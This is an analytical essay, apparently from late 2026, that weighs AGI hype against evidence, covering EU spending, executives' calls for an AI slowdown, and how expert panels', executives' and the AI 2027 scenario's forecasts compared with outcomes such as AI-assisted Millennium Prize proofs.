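| GPT@EC, the Commission's own generative AI project | about €7 million over three years |
| Commission cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft | nearly €200 million, 2020–2024 |
| Planned growth in EU data-centre capacity | threefold in five to seven years |
| Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity | 22% in 2024 |
| Data centres' share of electricity in Dublin and Meath | 48% in 2023 |

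The quotation shows that talk of AGI has reached official plans, but the figures don't show that such talk caused the spending. The Commission was paying for cloud services in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and Ireland's data centres were mostly built to serve ordinary internet companies. GPT@EC costs about €2.3 million a year out of an EU budget of nearly €200 billion.

The plan to triple data-centre capacity matters most, but a government could want more data centres for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as depending less on American suppliers. To show that hype is wasting money, critics would need to identify projects that officials would have rejected if they had expected AGI in 2050. Von der Leyen's speech doesn't help show this, because she was asking for a more flexible budget, which a government would also want if it had no idea when AGI was coming.

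### Large effects, spread over decades

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote LEAP's first report, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor are often listed as AI sceptics, but their position is quite different from Bender and Hanna's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society profoundly. They call it "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, which also transformed the world, but over decades and under human control.

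They divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a better language model, and companies build products with it. People start to use the products, and finally organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a breakthrough in methods doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. The limits are especially strict in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous.

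Electric power is their main example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, economists found little effect of electricity in the productivity figures. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners redesigned their factories around many small motors and trained people to work differently.

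Narayanan and Kapoor also question the idea of superintelligence. They think it is a mistake to place all minds on a single scale of intelligence with room for something vastly above us. In their view, power over the world is what counts in practice, and people have always increased theirs with tools. At some tasks, chance or the complexity of the world may leave little room for improvement. They predict, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events.

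This argument is stronger than the charge of hype because it gives a mechanism and makes predictions. It also explains how executives could be right about AI's test scores but wrong about its economic effects. It is weakest when applied to AI companies. A hospital must buy a new system, satisfy regulators and retrain its staff, whereas Anthropic can give its researchers a new model the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that developers can often improve AI only by testing it slowly and under supervision in the real world, as the makers of self-driving cars had to. That is true of driving, but seems much less true of designing the next language model.

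In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built AGI in a strong sense, and that if somebody built and deployed it soon, the result would not be normal. So the two sides' disagreement about society is largely about when, or whether, that kind of AGI will exist.

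### The executives ask for a slowdown

A simple theory of hype would not have predicted how the executives responded to a resignation in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Samrat X and Sharma (2026) in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, four days later he published his essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported him.

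*Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to a slowdown, arguing that competition already gives companies a reason to build AI safely. It also reports that Amodei wanted an antitrust exemption so that the labs could coordinate. Agreements between rivals to improve their products more slowly are normally suspect under competition law, because the rivals can use them to protect their profits.

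In November Amodei followed up with proposals for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour.

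Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* recorded that some critics in 2023 called the industry's warnings about extinction "self-serving hype". Warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. Rich companies can meet expensive safety rules more easily than newcomers can, and a slowdown that covers everyone lets the leaders keep their lead.

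This argument has some merit, particularly on the antitrust request, but the details of Amodei's plan fit regulatory capture rather poorly. A waiting period for models much stronger than existing ones would apply mainly to the few leading companies, including Anthropic, and hardly at all to a start-up. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors don't usually want to hear that a company's main product should improve more slowly. Still, a company gives up little by supporting a rule before it becomes law, and Amodei opposes a general pause. If the executives accepted binding limits that hurt them more than their rivals, that would be much better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

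The episode also exposes a weakness in arguing from motive. Critics used financial interest to explain why executives promised rapid progress, and some then used it to explain why the same people asked for slower progress. It could equally explain Zuckerberg's opposition. An explanation that fits anything an executive says can't show whether the statement is true, and critics make a similar objection to undefined claims of AGI. Samrat X and Sharma avoid this problem by pointing out that executives may be trying to fool people about AI and that AI may also be deadly.

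Von der Leyen, meanwhile, still treated the executives as authorities, although the signatories of the 2025 letter had asked her to seek impartial evidence. On 16 September she told the European Parliament that if the people developing the technology thought it was time to slow down, "then we should be too". This time she was citing their views in support of caution. She no longer thought Europe had to build the leading models to benefit from them, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). In *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission also promises to work with partner countries to evaluate models and give early warning of dangers, which could in time provide the independent evidence that the scientists wanted.

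### If the forecasts prove right

If Amodei's powerful AI existed by mid-2028, Newport's claim that the companies are many innovations away from anything like it would look badly wrong, and so would the charge that the forecasts were baseless. Companies that treated success in mathematics as a sign of wider ability would prove closer to the truth than Portegies allowed.

The complaint about von der Leyen's method would still hold if her date turned out to be roughly right. She would have been lucky, because picking a date from a sales pitch could easily have led her to Musk's even earlier one. The argument about financial interest would become more pressing, because a few companies would then control an extremely powerful technology while remaining the main source of information about it.

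The arguments about public money would be only partly right. Extra data centres would probably look like a good investment, though an "AI first" rule for every organisation could still waste money on tools that don't suit the job. Narayanan and Kapoor might still be right that hospitals and courts change slowly, but they have agreed that the world would no longer be on a normal path.

The case for dealing with present harms doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Someone whom a faulty algorithm rejects for a job needs a way to challenge the decision whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2060, and if it comes in 2028, many more people will soon need one.

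## How the panels' forecasts compare with what happened

The dates for some older AI forecasts have now passed, so readers can check them without relying on the executives or their critics. Most panels underestimated progress, especially in mathematics, but one large group of forecasters was roughly right about 2025.

### A tournament that ended before ChatGPT

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers published the scores that September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the specialists had each assigned to the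 AI advances that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier scores for that question are

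Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

Both Brier scores are far worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%. They look similar because no Brier score can be worse than 1, but the experts thought the event nearly four times as likely as the other group did. On a logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, the two groups differ by as much as forecasts of 20% and 75% would.

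If the four questions were unrelated, the experts' forecasts would imply a 1-in-500 chance of all four results, and the superforecasters' a chance of about 1 in 32,000. If the answers all depended on how good language models became, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The second pair of figures is probably closer to the truth, because much the same technology produced all four results. Both groups still look too cautious on those figures, but much less so than if the questions were unrelated.

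The superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions suited these assumptions because they concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it was still no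 more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

The organisers found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions, such as those on benchmarks and hydrogen prices, and their estimates of long-term risks. Accuracy on those questions therefore doesn't show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

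### A group that expected 2025 to be fast

The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on what they thought AI would achieve by the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and Kokotajlo's team, who wrote *AI 2027*.

These forecasters were far from representative of experts. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Critics might have expected this group to greatly overestimate AI progress.

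| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

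A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the performance of human experts. The organisers added results from OpenAI's o3 model to the starting scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some participants saw lower starting scores when they made their forecasts.

Two of the median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low, so forecasters did not all underestimate AI, at least on benchmarks in 2025. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

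The forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI. With hindsight, a better starting figure was $6.4 billion. The more optimistic respondents might have tripled that, which gives only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

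The same forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, partly because models had become more useful to novices than forecasters expected.

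### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's experts expected much slower progress in 2025 and 2026 than occurred. In the panel's first surveys, the median expert thought AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. The benchmark's problems resemble those a doctoral student might spend several days solving. Murphy and colleagues reported that only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. The median member of the public expected a score of 50%. Todd reports that AI reached 94% by September 2026.

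Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel, but he forecast that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had reached about 40% by the end of 2025, as the AI Digest's forecasters had predicted months before Todd made his forecast. AI's results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming-competition problems, surprised him even more. He forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI scored 53% a year before then.

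Revenue also grew faster than the panel forecast. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd may have overestimated revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year.

LEAP's eighth survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, asked for forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours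 by the end of the year was on track.

In the same survey, the median expert predicted that the horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months, while going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 means doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. The experts as a group therefore expected the trend to continue until the end of 2026 and then slow by at least a factor of four. This calculation is rough because the medians come from separate questions, but the superforecasters' answers also imply a slowdown, though a milder one.

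Growth in the horizon could slow, but the panel would need a reason to expect that so soon. If the horizon instead doubled every five and a half months, the slower of the two rates Kokotajlo has used, then starting from May it would reach eight hours around the end of 2026.

Scoring these forecasts before their deadlines is somewhat unfair because the first misses to appear will nearly always be underestimates. If someone expects 75% by 2030, reaching 75% in 2026 would show that the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2030. The AI Digest's questions avoid this problem because they all had the same deadline, and their results were more mixed.

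### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the most important open problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for each. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the others. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, with a quarter of experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. The median chance by 2030 was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. The researchers who answered ESPAI in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for such a solution. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

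On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The proof shows that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that shrinks and spins ever faster until the equations fail after a finite time. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the Clay Institute poses four versions of the problem, and that OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to a disproof.

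OpenAI had set an unreleased model to work on all six open problems, using up to 10,000 copies at once and millions of dollars of computing. The proof came after 88 hours. Rewriting it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown.

People may still deserve some of the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year with help from AI. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The pair had typed their drafts into one of OpenAI's products. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those drafts, and he said in a statement that he got no answer. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the work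 before its release, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models.

In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of another Millennium problem. It shows that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, exists as a consistent theory in four dimensions. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

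On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the problems. The hypothesis, which Riemann posed in 1859, sharply limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers by the next day. Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

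Forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics even after the Navier–Stokes proof. In LEAP's thirteenth wave, which came after the surveys described above, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Williams (2026) reports this figure in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* and adds that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

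### Why the official answers will come later

LEAP's question about the Millennium problems counts a problem as solved only if the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that this rule led him to put the chance by 2027 at 2%.

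The proofs appeared in autumn 2026, too late to count under the rules of the question for 2027. It should therefore resolve as "no", and Mayland's forecast should get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Mayland understood the rules, but anyone who saw only the score might think he had correctly predicted that AI wouldn't solve a Millennium problem by 2027.

The question for 2030 could resolve yes or no. The Clay Institute announced the Poincaré prize seven years after the proof came out, and a similar wait would put the Navier–Stokes announcement in 2033. Someone who expected the process to take three years would read "by 2030" as requiring a proof by about 2027. The panel's 20% is therefore less pessimistic than it looks, though nobody knows how many panellists read the rules as carefully as Mayland did. He gave 40% for 2030, mainly because Hassabis had suggested early in 2025 that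 Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from a solution.

The delay in checking the proofs should hardly matter by 2040. If the institute accepts one of them by then, the median expert's 60% will score 0.16, better than a coin toss. LEAP's experts were right that AI would probably do this by 2040, but wrong about how soon. Two or even seven years of checking can't explain the ESPAI researchers' forecast of 2054.

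LEAP also counts substantial help from AI, provided five specialists agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". This could be disputed for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI. Mathematicians are still checking that draft. If it is correct, people could have settled the hypothesis without AI, though perhaps not in the same way.

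Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a stricter test, which requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Only 17 people answered, and their median forecast in mid-2026 was December 2035. Alpöge's proof wouldn't qualify, because he guided the search. OpenAI's might, if a journal publishes it and the judges decide its model worked alone.

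### How much the misses prove

The XPT, LEAP and ESPAI all underestimated AI on mathematics, and the XPT and LEAP also underestimated it on other benchmarks. Todd's explanation of his own errors probably applies to many panellists. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

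Todd also misjudged what a small rise in a low score means. On many hard benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees a two-point gain and expects a few more points, but the same rate of improvement may soon produce gains of ten or twenty. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

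There is good evidence that panels have systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks. The evidence that they underestimate AI progress in general is weaker, because few of the outcomes are independent. The Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all test mathematics, and progress in programming comes from similar training methods. Revenue is more independent, but AI companies earn much of it by selling to programmers. It might be fair to count two or three independent surprises, regardless of how many questions covered them.

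Todd's choice of questions also matters, because he scored only a handful of LEAP's forecasts and the panel's first three surveys alone produced 68. He had also published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so fast progress makes him look good. But he reports his own worst misses and the revenue forecast that may prove too high, and others can check the benchmark scores he uses. He also found that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on the economy or employment yet.

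Questions about benchmarks and revenue are among the first to get clear answers, and AI has moved fastest in those areas. LEAP's forecasts about new drugs in 2040 won't resolve for many years. The institute could remove the bias in Todd's selection by scoring every LEAP forecast whose deadline has passed, whether or not the result was surprising.

### Whether mathematics should move a forecast of AGI

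The median expert in LEAP's survey gave roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The survey closed four months before the Navier–Stokes proof. That proof is a reason to raise the estimate only if it was more likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2039 than in one where it doesn't.

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. If the proofs were three times as likely in the first world, the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. If they were only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 1.2 to 4, or about 23%. Two people who agree about every theorem can therefore change their forecasts by very different amounts if they disagree about how much more likely the proofs were in the first world.

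People who favour a large change can point to AI's broad ability in mathematics. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems from different fields. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The best system solved nine, up from seven in the previous test, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. That month OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for them, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do all sorts of new things with them.

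AI may also have produced a new insight, which many people expected to remain beyond it. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Mathematicians haven't yet worked out whether the 17 million lines contain such an idea.

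In 2023 the researchers' date for machines that can do every task was 2047, and the next round of the survey put a Millennium-type proof about seven years after that. The dates are consistent, because a machine could match people at everything and still fail where people have failed, but they suggest that many researchers thought such a proof was harder than human-level work. Either human-level work is closer than they believed, or they were wrong about which was harder.

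People who favour a small change think the researchers had the order wrong. As the Leiden Declaration pointed out, computers can check proofs automatically, but developers have no equally reliable way to check a marketing plan or the handling of a difficult meeting. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. AI's abilities could also stay uneven within mathematics, as the mathematician Daniel Litt discusses in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. In the First Proof test, experts found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

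LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so when AGI arrives depends on the occupations where AI is weakest rather than on mathematics, where it is probably strongest.

The AI Digest survey also gives the sceptics some support. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be chance. Some people who expect HLMI later still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but think the scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in November, is one of them, so high scores alone shouldn't change his mind.

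The proofs seem to justify a moderate increase in the probability of early AGI. If they were 1.5 to 2 times as likely in a world with early AGI as in one without it, the median expert's 20% would rise to between 27% and 33%. These ratios are judgements that can't be measured, and they leave out any speed-up that mathematical ability brings to AI research. The increase should be largest for panellists who expected AGI late because they doubted that AI could have original ideas. A proof about prime numbers should matter much less to those who expected it late because AI lacks the data and experience to do most office jobs.

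## How executives', scenario writers' and critics' predictions turned out

Executives rarely give probabilities. They tend to say "probably" or "may", name a year and leave the milestone undefined, so grading their predictions takes more judgement than grading a panel's forecasts. The table covers their best-known claims that gave a date, with outcomes as of 5 December 2026.

| Claim | Due | Outcome | What remains unclear |
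|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Missed | How to measure "smarter" |
| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Mostly missed, except in programming | How much agents would have to change a company's output |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed for code in general | Whose code he meant |
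| Hassabis, early 2025: Google DeepMind perhaps a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem | Around mid-2026 | Nearly right about AI, wrong about the company | Whether a rival's success counts |
| Musk, early 2026: AGI | End of 2026 | Open, but very unlikely | His definition |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open | Whether an unreleased model counts |
| Musk, August 2026: AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Open | Whether one failure would refute it |

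Musk made the first claim to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes him as guessing "probably around the end of next year". BusinessLive (2024) quotes a looser answer from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which extends the deadline to April 2026. AI missed that deadline too, even by the standards of an optimist like Amodei, who in January 2026 still thought that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields was at least a year away.

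One miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who said "probably", but Musk has missed repeatedly. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an unsigned review of executives' forecasts, he has predicted AGI within a year for several years running. In July 2026 he said AI would surpass human intelligence within five years (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). A month later he made the claim about digital work, which covers research, legal work and design, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026). In September he expected AI to outperform people in every field by the end of 2027 or 2028 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). His July forecast may have referred to the combined intelligence of all humanity, which in 2024 he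 had expected AI to surpass by 2029. If so, his date slipped by about two years.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk just moved his old prediction from 2025 to 2027. The dates mostly support Marcus's claim. Musk's deadline was nearly 21 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away at the end of August 2026, so it came only five months closer in 29 months. The comparison is a little unfair to Musk, because his new prediction, that AI will do every digital task at a superhuman level, is harder to meet than his old one, that AI would be "smarter" in some unspecified sense.

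Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, so his claim is almost impossible to refute. Taken as a forecast, it came true mainly for programmers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Agents for everyday errands did badly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that companies had hoped training on mathematics and code would carry over to tasks such as booking a flight, as earlier training in following instructions had carried over to almost everything. The mathematics and code training didn't carry over, and companies couldn't easily train models on errands directly, because checking whether an AI has done an errand properly is much harder than checking mathematics or code.

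### Whose code, and by when

In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei predicted that it would take AI only three to six months to reach the point of writing 90% of code, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades this prediction as missed. Intelligibberish complains that after the deadline the claim quietly became one about code at Anthropic.

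The two versions can differ enormously. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading AI companies write 1% of the world's new code, and that AI writes 90% of their code but 30% of everyone else's. AI's share of all code is then

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 31%

The choice of date also matters. By June 2026, Amodei could say that AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies, so a forecast limited to those companies would have been roughly right, though perhaps some months early. A forecast about all code was almost certainly wrong in September 2025, and nobody measures the world's code well enough to say when it will come true. "Missed" is a fair grade because Amodei's audience would naturally have understood "code" to mean code in general.

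Even if AI does write 90% of code, it may not have replaced much of what programmers used to write by hand. A programmer who writes 100 lines a day could start accepting another 900 from an AI. The AI's share would then be 90%, but the programmer would still be writing as much by hand as before. The new lines might be tests and throwaway tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

### Six months that take up to eighteen

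Todd thinks AI company leaders have been too optimistic over the past 18 months, but "only a little". His rule of thumb is that what they said would take six months took six to 18. The rule covers short-term promises, and the obvious way to extend it to longer ones is to multiply the promised time by one to three.

| Promise | Promised wait | Latest date under the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
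| 90% of code | 6 months at most | September 2026 | Kept for Anthropic's code, not shown for all code |
| Agents in the workforce | 12 months | January 2028 | Open outside programming |
| A Millennium problem | About 18 months | Mid-2029 | Kept by OpenAI after about 20 months |
| AI smarter than any one person | Nearly 21 months | Mid-2029 | Open |

The rule has held so far, but it hasn't been tested hard. For Musk's promise, it allows any date in a window of almost three and a half years. Only the mathematics forecast clearly supports it, and the verdict on code again depends on whose code one counts. The rule fails badly for Musk's predictions about driverless cars, which Marcus says have been ridiculously overoptimistic for a decade, though Todd wasn't writing about cars.

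The same people look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger, which had settled five of its eleven forecasts by September 2026. All three settled forecasts from company leaders were wrong. The only correct forecast of the five came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had bet Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The difference arises partly because the ledger counts a forecast that comes true three months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true, so "always late" and "only a little too optimistic" can both be accurate. The choice of statements matters more, because the ledger logs "the loudest public predictions", and predictions usually attract attention by being extreme. Including routine statements about next year's models would probably make executives look better. A fair test would need every dated statement by the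 main executives, which nobody seems to have collected.

The verdict on a forecast can also depend on what the grader measures. The ledger's other miss is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The ledger's test is whether the number of radiologists fell, and that number grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The growth refutes the advice about training, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than people do.

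Todd also worked out his rule after seeing the results, in a period when AI progress sped up. If progress slowed, promises that assumed the recent pace would come true later than the rule allows for.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gave numbers and dates, so it is much easier to grade. The AI Futures Project, its authors' organisation, has done so twice. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%, depending on the method, and used about 75% in their forecasts.

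The pace is a ratio of two lengths of time:

pace = months the scenario allowed for some progress ÷ months the progress took

If a test score reaches 60% after six months in the scenario but takes eight months in reality, the pace is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Dividing the scenario's time to an event by the pace gives a revised date. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI taking over all coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this takes 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, until December 2027. Superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. In February the group pushed these dates back by a further six months to a year because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

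The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software faults. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. The revenue prediction for the end of 2025 was closer, at $18 billion, when OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion. The prediction for September 2026 was far too low, at $38 billion for the largest company, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

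The authors were also wrong about politics and competition. They expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they estimated the actual lead at zero to two months. They expected China to consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026, but in August they saw no sign that it had. Lifland and colleagues call their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error, because the poll they had chosen showed no rise.

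The authors should have expected a pace below 100%, since the scenario was faster than most of their own median forecasts. Kokotajlo also had an earlier success with *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in 2021. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thought a reader in 2025 could have mistaken it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the intervening years. Alexander is Kokotajlo's co-author, but anyone can check his judgment against the 2021 post.

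### What self-grading can hide

The 65% and 75% figures aren't directly comparable, because in August the authors dropped old predictions from the calculation. These included the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counts. The change is defensible, since a measure of current pace shouldn't depend on last year's scores forever. The rise suggests that AI sped up during 2026, but some of it may come from this change.

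The February figure also depended on how the authors averaged the predictions. They averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58–66%. A plain average would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. They rejected these higher figures, which would have made the scenario look better, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 66% of the pace predicted in the group's published graph. That graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace the model should have shown. An outside grader would probably have used the published graph.

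AI Futures Project may also have graded itself too harshly on how much AI speeds up research. After the scenario came out, METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. AI Futures Project therefore lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, which made later progress look behind schedule even though AI had improved a good deal during the year. In a reply to a reader, it said this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. Research speed-up was still the weakest category in August, but in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. AI can't plausibly have improved that much in three months, so at least one of the two estimates was probably far off.

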